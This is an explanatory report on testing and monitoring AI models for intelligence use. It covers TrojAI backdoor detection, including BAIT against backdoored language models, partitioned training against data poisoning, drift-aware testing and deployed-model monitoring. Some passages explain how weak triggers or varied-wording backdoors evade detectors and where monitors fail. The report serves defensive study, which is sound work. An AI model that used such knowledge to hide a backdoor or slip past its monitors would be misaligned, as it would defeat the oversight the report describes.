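### TrojAI and the search for hidden backdoors

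An agency that buys a finished model often can't inspect the data used to train it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find backdoors in such models. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

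NIST and other testers built sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The testers then tested the software on models the teams had never seen. Because they built the models for the programme, the results don't come from working intelligence systems, though some tasks were close to intelligence work. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, programme manager Kristopher Reese describes overhead images in which the trigger was a red X beside a parked aircraft.

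The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the developers have similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that reliably pushes the model towards one wrong answer. If such a pattern works on many different inputs, the model is suspect. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but it was arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

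The testers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best results that three groups of researchers reached with trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Models tested | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 |
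| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text, March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers of Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with a high AUC can still give a buyer many false alarms. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow similarly shaped bell curves, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 can catch 84 per cent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 16 per cent of clean ones. In at least some rounds, half of the models had backdoors, but if only ten of 1,000 purchased models had one, the detector would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 158. It may still help the buyer choose which models to examine further, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for accusing a supplier.

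The perfect score on language models also needs explaining, because Reese and colleagues elsewhere call these models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The winning detectors' methods partly explain the score. One of them, BAIT, exploits a backdoored model's memorisation of a particular response. Given just the first word of that response, the model tends to complete the rest with unusual certainty, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a fixed sentence that follows.

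The backdoors in that round all produced fixed text, which suits this method. If a backdoor made a model play down reports about one country in different words each time, there would be no fixed sentence to find.

The backdoors were also strong, with triggers that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the four perfect detectors on only 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But on an earlier set of question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05. Weak backdoors matter because an attacker may have many chances to use them. If a painted symbol fools a ship detector only 30 per cent of the time, a navy that paints it on ten ships has a 97 per cent chance of hiding at least one, provided the outcomes are independent.

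Detectors also tended to overfit to the round they were built for. Many were sensitive to details such as how long the testers had trained a model. NIST warns that public leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

Some false alarms came from what the programme called natural trojans. These are shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that a model learns from unpoisoned data and that closely resemble planted triggers. An agency shouldn't dismiss such an alarm, because an opponent who discovers the shortcut can exploit it without poisoning anything.

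Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminates by the share of ordinary accuracy that remains. On street-sign classifiers, deleting some of the model's weights scored 0.52. The triggers still worked 24 per cent of the time, and clean models given the same treatment were left with only 51 per cent accuracy. A method from the research institute SRI, which corrects the model's internal signals as it runs, cut the triggers' success to 7 per cent and left clean models with 98 per cent accuracy. But its developers had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, which a real buyer would seldom have. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders still can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

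### A vote among 101 models

Most of these defences rely on rules of thumb, and Reese and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse" contest in which attackers adapt and break them. Partitioned training offers firmer protection because it sets a mathematical limit on the effect a given number of poisoned examples can have.

Developers divide the training data into 101 separate shares, train one model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule, such as one based on the example's hash, assigns each example to a single share, so each example helps train only one model.

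Say that 70 models label an image "launcher" and 31 label it "lorry". At worst, one poisoned example takes complete control of one model and turns a vote for "launcher" into a vote for "lorry". After k poisoned examples, "launcher" still wins if

70 − k > 31 + k, which means k < 19.5.

Up to 19 poisoned examples therefore can't change the answer. With 19, the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and a twentieth could reverse it. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the system works, because the calculation assumes the worst about every model trained on poisoned data.

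The guarantee depends on how the attacker acts. Editing an existing image changes its hash and may move it to another share, which affects two models, so the same vote is safe against only nine edits. The guarantee also differs from image to image, and a vote of 52 to 49 can withstand one added example. An agency could therefore show analysts how many changes each detection can withstand. That number would measure how stable the answer is under poisoning, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

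The drawback is that each model learns from only about 1 per cent of the data. If the agency has 300 images of a rare launcher, each model trains on about three. The individual models will be weaker, and their vote may be less accurate than one model trained on everything. RAND had a similar problem when it split its data among just three models. Using fewer, larger shares helps accuracy, but the guarantee then covers fewer added examples. With 11 models, even a unanimous vote is safe against only five.

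NSA and its partners also recommend combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. That reasoning holds if the models learn from separate data, but if they all train on the same data, one poisoned example reaches every model. The same problem arises if developers build all 101 models on one poisoned pretrained model.

Partitioned training does not guarantee protection against large-scale poisoning. A unanimous vote of 101 models is safe against 50 added examples, but Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images in their attack and Souly and colleagues used 250 documents. Partitioned training therefore makes most sense after hashes, signatures and limits on each supplier have kept out large-scale poisoning.

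The guarantee doesn't cover decoys placed in front of a sensor either. If the camera photographs a convincing inflatable launcher, all 101 models may vote for "launcher". The classification would be wrong, even though the calculation would correctly show that 50 poisoned examples could not have changed it.

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine safeguards, because none is sufficient alone. The main threats and controls match up as follows:

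| Threat | Controls that help | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Files swapped at an expired web address | Hashes | Files that were false from the start |
| Labels altered in storage | Signatures, append-only ledger | False labels from someone with a valid key |
| Edited pictures passed off as originals | Content credentials | Honest photographs of staged scenes |
| False stories copied across many websites | Counting separate origins, grading each claim | Falsehoods on subjects with little reliable coverage |
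| A few poisoned training examples | Filtering, partitioned training | Enough examples to overturn the vote |
| A backdoor in a purchased model | Certification, weight analysis, trigger inversion | Weak triggers, responses with no fixed wording |
| Altered pixels or printed patterns | Adversarial training | Alterations unlike those used in training |
| Physical decoys | Independent sensors and human sources | Decoys that are convincing to all of them |

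## How should a model be tested before analysts rely on it?

Before analysts rely on a model, someone has to estimate how accurate it will be in their conditions and how long it will stay accurate, because clean data and careful training don't guarantee that it will work there. The usual laboratory test estimates both poorly because it takes the test data from the same period as the training data.

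### How a random split leaks the future

Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. In a common version, ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into ten random parts, hold out each part in turn for testing and average the ten scores. This works well only if the data doesn't change over time, because the model trains on examples from the same periods it is tested on.

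In a five-year set of airfield photographs, a new type of launcher might first appear in the fourth year and be in 50 of the images. A random 90/10 split would put about 45 of these in the training set and five in the test set, some perhaps taken on the same afternoon as training images. The model would probably recognise the launcher in the five test images. But a model already in use when the launcher first appeared would have had no examples of it to learn from.

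Developers often rescale their data, for example by subtracting the average brightness from every image. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that if they calculate that average before splitting the data, information about the test period leaks into training. The review also points out that no split can reveal drift if all the data comes from a single moment. A validator should therefore check when the examples were collected before considering the score.

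### TESSERACT's three rules

In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) set three rules for testing malware classifiers and published software that applies them. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates. And the test set must contain a realistic proportion of malware, which they put at about 10 per cent for the Android apps they studied.

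The rule about dates stops a model from learning the wrong distinction. If an agency's images with launchers came from 2025 and its images without launchers came from 2021, a model could score well by recognizing differences between the cameras used in those years.

The proportion of each class in the test data can matter as much as the order of the data. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier called Drebin on data that was 90 per cent malware. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.39 when malware made up 10 per cent of the test set and 0.80 when it made up 90 per cent. The researchers changed the proportion only by removing harmless apps from the test set.

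Intelligence testers seldom know the true base rate, but they can measure recall and the false-positive rate and then calculate precision for several plausible base rates. The resulting range is more useful to an analyst than any single figure. For the launcher detector in the earlier examples, precision would be 8 per cent if one image in 1,000 shows a launcher and 83 per cent if one in 20 does.

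To measure performance over time, Kan and colleagues score the model separately for each month and calculate the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT (area under time):

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] · Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1,

where P(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6. It is close to an ordinary average, except that the first and last months count half as much as the others.

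The researchers used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained Drebin, a simple linear model, and DeepDrebin, a neural network, on the apps from 2014 and tested both on apps from the next 48 months without retraining.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| First 3 months after training (AUT of F1) | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| First 24 months (AUT of F1) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
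| All 48 months (AUT of F1) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Leakage caused only part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.50. In cross-validation, the classifiers trained on nine-tenths of the apps from all five years. In the time-ordered test, they trained only on apps from 2014 and then went four years without an update, which few security companies would allow. The first three months of that test are a better guide to how a fresh model performs, and over that period the score fell by 0.10 for Drebin and 0.12 for DeepDrebin.

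Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the 48 months, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 and its recall 0.39. Precision held steady for the first two years while recall fell, so users who judged the classifier by its alerts would have seen little sign of the decline. A validator should ask for monthly recall separately.

The length of the test also affected which model looked better. DeepDrebin did better over 24 months, but its advantage disappeared over 48 months, although the researchers' earlier work had suggested that deep learning resisted ageing.

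Even these scores may be too high, because Kan and colleagues left out doubtful cases. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three, which make up about 9 per cent of the archive they drew on. An analyst can't leave out doubtful images, so testers should include them and report those results separately.

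The size of the effect varies by task. Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found no significant decline in models that predict which code contains security flaws. The researchers sorted the data by date into ten equal parts, trained on the oldest four, tuned the model on the fifth and tested it on the other five. This is weak evidence of stability. A two-sided rank test on five points normally reaches significance only if every period is worse than the one before, so it would have missed a real decline that included one good period.

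### A shelf life of 7.5 months

A time-ordered test can also help an agency decide how long to trust a model. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND report for the US Air Force. They studied two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware, and found drift in the standard datasets for both.

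Their method starts by dividing a dated dataset into periods. Evaluators train a model on one period, test it on later ones and estimate how fast it loses accuracy. From this decay rate they calculate a shelf life, the time before accuracy falls below an agreed minimum and the system needs complete retraining. If the loss is steady,

shelf life = (starting accuracy − minimum accuracy) / loss per month.

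A model that starts at 94 per cent, loses 1.2 points a month and must stay above 85 per cent is usable for 7.5 months (9 / 1.2).

Small errors in the inputs change the estimated shelf life a lot. If the true loss is between 0.9 and 1.5 points a month, the shelf life is between six and ten months. If the developers measured the starting accuracy on a random split and got 97 per cent instead of 94, they would calculate a shelf life of ten months, but the model would be below the minimum accuracy for the last two and a half.

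Steier and colleagues point out that when data has a short shelf life, there is also less of it to train on, which limits how accurate a model can be. An agency that obtains 60 images of a rare launcher each year would have fewer than 40 from the last 7.5 months. Older images help only if the launcher and its surroundings still look much the same.

As a further check, RAND recommends the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single measurement. For every possible value, the tester finds the share of each sample at or below it. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares:

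D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

If 30 per cent of last year's images and 45 per cent of this year's have a brightness of 50 or less, and no other value gives a wider gap, D is 0.15. With 100 images from each year, D has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.15. With 1,000 from each year, the limit is about 0.06 and the change is clear. With a million from each, even a gap of 0.002 would be significant, though it would probably make no difference to the model.

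The test shows only that the inputs have changed. It would detect a harmless change, such as a brighter camera, but miss the militia's takeover of the delivery vans. Evaluators still need labelled examples from the later period to determine whether the model has got worse.

### Where a straight line misleads

Drebin's scores did not fall in a straight line. These are its AUT scores for selected three-month periods after training:

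| Months | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 25–27 | 43–45 | 46–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

With a minimum score of 0.60, the classifier would have failed by months 13 to 15. A linear trend fitted to the first nine months, when the score fell by about 0.005 a quarter, would have predicted that failure about seven years later. The score recovered to 0.55 near the end of the fourth year and then collapsed, so a single good quarter late in a model's life is no reason to extend its use.

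An average decay rate can also hide much faster decay in one group. In the 7.5-month example, suppose a tenth of the images show mountains, and the model loses 6.6 points of accuracy a month on those and 0.6 on the rest. The average loss is still 1.2 points a month. But if accuracy starts at 94 per cent on all terrain, the model becomes unfit for mountains in about six weeks and stays fit for other terrain for 15 months. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers statistical tests for finding such groups and the variables that explain their decline. The tests work best on tables of data, so an agency would first have to describe its images by features such as terrain, season and sensor.

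*An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) models the ageing of network-security data with a curve instead of a straight line, and makes a dataset's useful life depend on how fast threats change. Even a better curve can't predict when sudden changes will happen, such as a war starting or an army repainting its lorries. Evaluators can get a more cautious estimate by repeating the calculation from several starting dates and using the shortest result. Even then, it is best to treat the end of the estimated shelf life as the latest date for a new test, because the model may fail long before it.

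### New regions, seasons and sensors

A time-ordered test covers only the changes that occurred during the test period. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in those conditions. It adds that dirt on a sensor or even an update to its software can shift the data.

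Testers can simulate an unfamiliar setting by holding out a whole region, season or sensor. With images from five regions, they train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every region. If the model may be used somewhere new, the lowest of the five scores is the one to plan around. This kind of test would probably have exposed the weakness of the Air Force target recogniser before anyone gave it data from a different sensor.

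Testing every combination of region, season and sensor soon becomes impractical. Five regions, four seasons and three sensors make 60 combinations. To estimate recall of around 90 per cent to within ten points, testers need roughly 35 images of launchers for each combination, or 2,100 in total, and few agencies will have that many images of a rare launcher. Testers can start with the combinations analysts expect to face and tell the analysts which ones nobody has tested.

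Testers should also check calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence scores match its accuracy. They group the answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They should do this separately for the held-out regions and sensors. For the Air Force recogniser, confidence and accuracy differed by about 65 percentage points.

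A model that fails this check is hard to repair in advance. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, a study of network intrusion detectors, notes that recalibration needs labelled examples from the new environment, so recalibrating offers no assurance about attacks that nobody has seen yet. When the researchers held out one type of attack at a time, the detector did worst on the type that most resembled harmless traffic, not the one that differed most from other attacks. If the same holds for imagery, testers should hold out the launcher that looks most like a lorry as well as the one that looks least like other launchers.

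### Simulated poisoning and deception

Ordinary tests catch an attack only if it lowers the model's ordinary performance. The National Academies therefore recommend red-teaming in close cooperation with the testers. The red team finds out which attacks are feasible, the developers train the model to resist them, and the testers check whether the training worked.

Testers can't try every backdoor trigger. A painted eight-by-eight grid of black or white squares allows 2⁶⁴ patterns, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years. Testers wouldn't need to try every pattern, because near-copies of a trigger often work too, but varying the colour, shape, size and position adds many more possible triggers.

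The National Academies suggest planting a simulated backdoor that makes the model fail, then checking whether the software that monitors the model detects the failure. This is a good test of the monitor, provided the simulated failure is realistic. A backdoor that ruins every answer is easy to detect, but one that hides a single ship in a thousand would barely change the model's average performance, and a monitor that passed the easy test might miss it. Testers should use backdoors of different strengths, including some that affect only one kind of target.

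The red team can test resistance to poisoning by adding a known number of false examples to a copy of the training data, retraining the model and measuring the damage. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples shows roughly how much access an attacker would need. To test physical deception, the red team should use decoys and paint schemes that the developers haven't seen, because otherwise the test measures only how well the model handles deceptions they already knew about.

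### Testing the analyst and the model together

Analysts may check a model less when it is more accurate, so a more accurate model does not always lead to more accurate reports. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* cites research by Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stay alert when a system often fails.

A more accurate model could leave more false alerts in a report if analysts trust it more and catch fewer of its errors. Suppose one model produces 100 false alerts and a wary analyst catches 80, leaving 20 in the report. A second model produces only 40, but the analyst has come to trust it and catches 12, leaving 28. A test of the models alone would favour the second because it wouldn't measure how many false alerts the analyst catches.

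Testers can measure how a model affects analysts' judgments by randomly assigning analysts to work with or without it, giving both groups the same images and the same amount of time. The images should include some that the model gets wrong and for which testers know the correct answer. The pace has to be realistic, because a test that allows ten minutes per image doesn't show how analysts will perform when they have 20 seconds in a war. Earlier automation has shown the danger of trusting a system too much. US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, and their operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system.

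Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that testing should cover people, data and software together. Pfaff notes that a person can check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor data but can't check an assessment of the enemy's intentions in the same way, and that even a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern. Pfaff proposes measuring whether a system makes a situation easier to understand, helps its users form plausible explanations and improves their decisions through feedback. These are sensible aims for software that writes assessments, but they are much harder to score than recall. For classifiers, counting the errors that reach the finished report is a more practical start.

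### NGA's accreditation of vision models

The best-documented testing scheme in an intelligence agency is NGA's Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM, which began as a pilot in 2024. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of how a programme develops and tests its models. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) reports Whitworth as saying that accreditation would take account of a model's maturity and address its quality, not its autonomy.

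DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reports that Whitworth linked the pilot to positive identification, the requirement to be sure what a target is before striking it, and hoped the pilot would set a common standard across the Defense Department. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) reports that he also had the wider intelligence community in mind.

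NGA has since written evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a document that describes a model. By May 2025, it had accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says*. In May 2026, the agency was inviting companies to submit their vision models to a 90-day accreditation process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that companies that pass could have an advantage in winning contracts.

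This is more than most agencies have disclosed, but accreditation doesn't show how accurate a model is over a particular country in winter. Good development and test procedures only make an accurate model more likely. NGA's announcement of the pilot doesn't include a pass mark or an expiry date for accreditations. If a model has a shelf life of 7.5 months from the end of its training data, a 90-day process takes up three of those months. The process also covers only about one season, so testers have to rely on archived images for the other three.

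### What the rules require and what testers have done

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, sets one of the clearer US testing requirements. As the National Academies quote it, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the department's independent testing office, must evaluate the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems under the office's oversight "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The requirement does not clearly cover a classifier that only sorts images for an analyst, even if the analyst's report later leads to a strike.

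Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It sets rules for the ministry's own teams but does not show which tests a team ran on a particular model.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June repeated this target. The memorandum made assurance, meaning confidence that systems are reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it.

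Kane and Chaudhry cite no case in which anyone has used the power to waive a test for an intelligence classifier. The 30-day target applies to frontier models, such as the language models in the Maven Smart System, not to NGA's specialised vision models. The table separates rules and advice from what the public record shows.

| Practice | Rule or advice | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
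| Testing weapons in realistic conditions, with enemy action | Directive 3000.09 requires it for systems under the testing office's oversight | The office lost about half its staff in 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list |
| A testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI | Congress authorised all three, with deadlines | The Pentagon had missed the deadlines and set up none of them by August 2026 |
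| Accrediting vision models | NGA invites companies to take part | NGA had accredited two models by May 2025 |
| Estimating decay and shelf life | Steier and colleagues recommend it for cybersecurity systems | No published result for an intelligence model |
| Planting a simulated backdoor to test a monitor | The National Academies recommend it | No published result for an intelligence model |
| Comparing a model with human analysts | Kane and Chaudhry recommend it, using classified operational data | The 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven with its analysts in 2024 |

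Because the entries are empty, outsiders have no grounds for assuming that anyone has run these tests, although agencies could have run them and kept the results secret.

### Thirty days or eighteen months

Delay also does harm. Permission to run software on a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. After a year's wait, the model with a shelf life of 7.5 months would have fallen from 94 to under 80 per cent accuracy, making it unfit for use before it was fielded. If fielded after 30 days, it would still be about 93 per cent accurate. Meanwhile, analysts without a model may leave most images unopened and miss whatever those images show.

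NGA's leaders make a similar case. Bredenkamp (2026), in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, calls AI tools for processing the agency's data "a national security imperative". Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) reports that NGA has also set up a Rapid Capabilities Office that will take more risk to adopt new tools sooner.

The argument against a 30-day deadline is that it helps only if the model is as good as its supplier claims. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks from suppliers and cannot independently check whether Maven's accuracy has improved since 2024. They also argue that haste can slow adoption, because soldiers stop using software that fails in ways nobody warned them about. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the two do not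 oppose faster fielding and call the removal of the old barriers necessary and overdue.

They propose separating security review from accuracy testing. A security review checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, and the Pentagon could replace a long review with provisional approval and continuous monitoring. They would keep the accuracy test, which measures whether the model finds launchers, independent and compulsory however fast the security review becomes. This is persuasive because most of the delay they document comes from security approval, which can be sped up without shortening the accuracy test.

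An agency can also test a new model's accuracy in hours if it keeps a set of recent, labelled images ready. It has to keep the images secret and replace them regularly. If a supplier could submit 20 versions of a model, each 90 per cent accurate, for a test on 400 images and keep the best score, luck alone could raise that score by nearly three points. The replacement images also need labels, which are slow to obtain in intelligence work regardless of the Pentagon's deadline.

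## How can a deployed model be monitored and updated when the truth arrives late?

A shelf life estimated before deployment can't account for an unexpected war or a new sensor, so someone has to keep checking the model while analysts use it. The most direct check is to compare the model's answers with correct labels, but in intelligence work many of these arrive months later or never. Developers therefore have to combine the few errors they can confirm with indirect signs, such as changes in the inputs. There is little settled guidance on how to do this. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), found that practitioners repeatedly asked for it.

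### Detectors that count errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) applies a rule from factory quality control. After each labelled example, it updates p, the share of answers so far that were wrong, and the standard error of that share, σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of examples. It also stores the values from the point at which p + σ was lowest, p_min and σ_min. It issues a warning when p + σ reaches p_min + 2σ_min, and it declares drift when

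p + σ ≥ p_min + 3σ_min.

Suppose a classifier has mislabelled 4 per cent of 1,000 images. The standard error is about 0.6 points, and the drift alarm goes off when the running error rate plus its standard error reaches 5.9 per cent. If the error rate on new images doubles to 8 per cent, the alarm goes off after about 470 more labels. An annotator who labels 80 images a day would produce those in six working days. If the labels arrive three months after the images, the alarm is also delayed by three months.

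ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than would be expected by chance, it drops the older part. The window shrinks after a change and grows while the error rate is stable, so nobody has to choose its length.

Both methods need labels, and both can miss the errors that matter most when targets are rare. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a fall in recall from 90 to 60 per cent raises the overall error rate only from 1.05 to 1.2 per cent. An agency would do better to run the detector only on confirmed launchers, but it would then have far fewer labels to work with.

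*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, June 2026) compared 15 methods for detecting or adapting to drift on six artificial data streams with drift at known points and two real streams, of electricity prices and network traffic. It scored each method by the AUC of the classifier that the method kept up to date, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the artificial streams, a single decision tree with ADWIN averaged 0.60. An adaptive random forest, which takes a vote among many trees and uses a drift detector such as ADWIN to decide when to replace each one, averaged 0.94. Most of that gain probably came from the forest's ability to replace one tree after an alarm and keep the others.

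The forest lost its lead on the real streams, scoring 0.73 against 0.76 for the single tree with ADWIN. Another ensemble, which reweights its classifiers on each new block of data, scored 0.88. These real-data scores should be treated with some caution because the tables for two groups of detectors contain almost the same numbers, possibly through a copying error. Every classifier in the comparison also had some form of drift handling, so there is no baseline for judging how much the weaker methods helped, if at all. The classifiers could also learn from the correct label immediately after each prediction, which an intelligence service can't arrange.

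### Detectors that compare inputs

An input detector compares recent data with a reference set, ideally the frozen baseline, and needs no labels. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, described earlier, does this for one feature at a time, such as brightness. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a similarity score, k, which is 1 for two identical images and approaches 0 as they become less alike:

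k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / s),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the images' feature values and s sets the scale. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 · average k(old, new).

If January and July images are as similar to each other as images within each month are, the terms cancel and the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each month but only 0.45 between them, the result is 0.3. To test whether chance could explain a value that large, software shuffles the images between the two months many times and recalculates the result each time. If only one shuffle in 200 gives a value as high, the change is significant at the 1 per cent level.

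Unlike a test of single features, MMD can detect the earlier change involving lorries and water towers, but it can miss a change in only one of many features.

### One false alarm a day

A test at the 1 per cent level gives a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. An agency that tests 100 stable features every day should expect about one false alarm a day. If the features are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on 63 per cent of days.

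The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at 0.01 per cent, and false alarms fall to about one every 100 days. However, the tests also become less sensitive. With 1,000 images in each sample, the gap required to trigger an alarm in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rises from about 0.07 to 0.10.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income records in which nothing changed. One detector was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts each feature into bins and compares the share of records in each. Companies commonly set its alarm at 0.2. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 250 or more on less than one. The fixed alarm level explains much of this, because with ten bins and 50 records,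 chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will almost always exceed 0.2. A team that receives 50 images of a port each day would have the same problem.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MMD raised false alarms on less than one day in 30. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced the false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it. When Singh shifted the ages in the records by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change on as many as 90 per cent of days, while MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing.

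Some alarms are unhelpful because they correctly detect a change in the inputs that does no harm. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that stops a detector from automatically judging unfamiliar recordings. Both genuine and fake speech set it off, as did some recordings from the same benchmark as the training data. An intelligence service that screens intercepted calls could expect similar alerts whenever a telephone network changes its equipment.

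The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to raise an alarm only when the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, rises too far above its normal level, which is closer to what analysts need to know. But estimating errors from inputs alone requires assuming that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

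### What input monitors miss before the labels arrive

That assumption fails in strict concept drift, as with the militia's unmodified vans. Solozobov demonstrated the problem in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026), using 590,540 online transactions from a public fraud dataset, a civilian stand-in. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days. Over the next five 30-day periods, three monitors tracked the transactions' features, the model's scores and its uncertainty.

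| Change that Solozobov introduced | Periods in which the monitors responded |
|---|---|
| Noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in features and altered labels | 5 of 5 |
| Altered labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, Solozobov relabelled more and more fraud as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2 per cent. The monitors' output did not change, because they never used the labels and the features stayed the same. The zero therefore illustrates a known mathematical limit. Solozobov counted a response when the monitors' combined score fell clearly below the score for the same 30 days without the added change. A real monitor has no unaltered copy of the month for comparison, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look.

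Solozobov also lists signs that might reveal a change in the correct labels, though the experiment did not test these signs. Two models trained on different data may start to disagree, or human reviewers may override the model more often. Some labels arrive early, and evaluators can use them to estimate the final error rate. In intelligence work, early labels are likely to be biased. A launcher that fires may be confirmed within minutes, while one that stays in a shed may never be confirmed. If the model is better at finding launchers in the open, recall estimated from the early cases will be too high.

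Evaluators should file each label under the date of the image, not the date the label arrived. Otherwise a batch of old, easy cases confirmed in March could hide a failure that began in February.

### The price of 385 launchers

The surest way to shorten the wait is to pay annotators to label recent data, but rare targets make this expensive. To measure a recall of about 90 per cent to within 3 points at 95 per cent confidence, evaluators need

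n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385

real launchers. If one image in 200 shows a launcher, a base rate of 0.5 per cent, they would have to label about 77,000 randomly chosen images to find that many.

A security analyst can review about 80 software samples a day, according to *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, one person would need almost four years to review 77,000 items. Images may be quicker, but at 30 seconds each, 77,000 would still take 80 eight-hour days and yield only one recall figure for one period.

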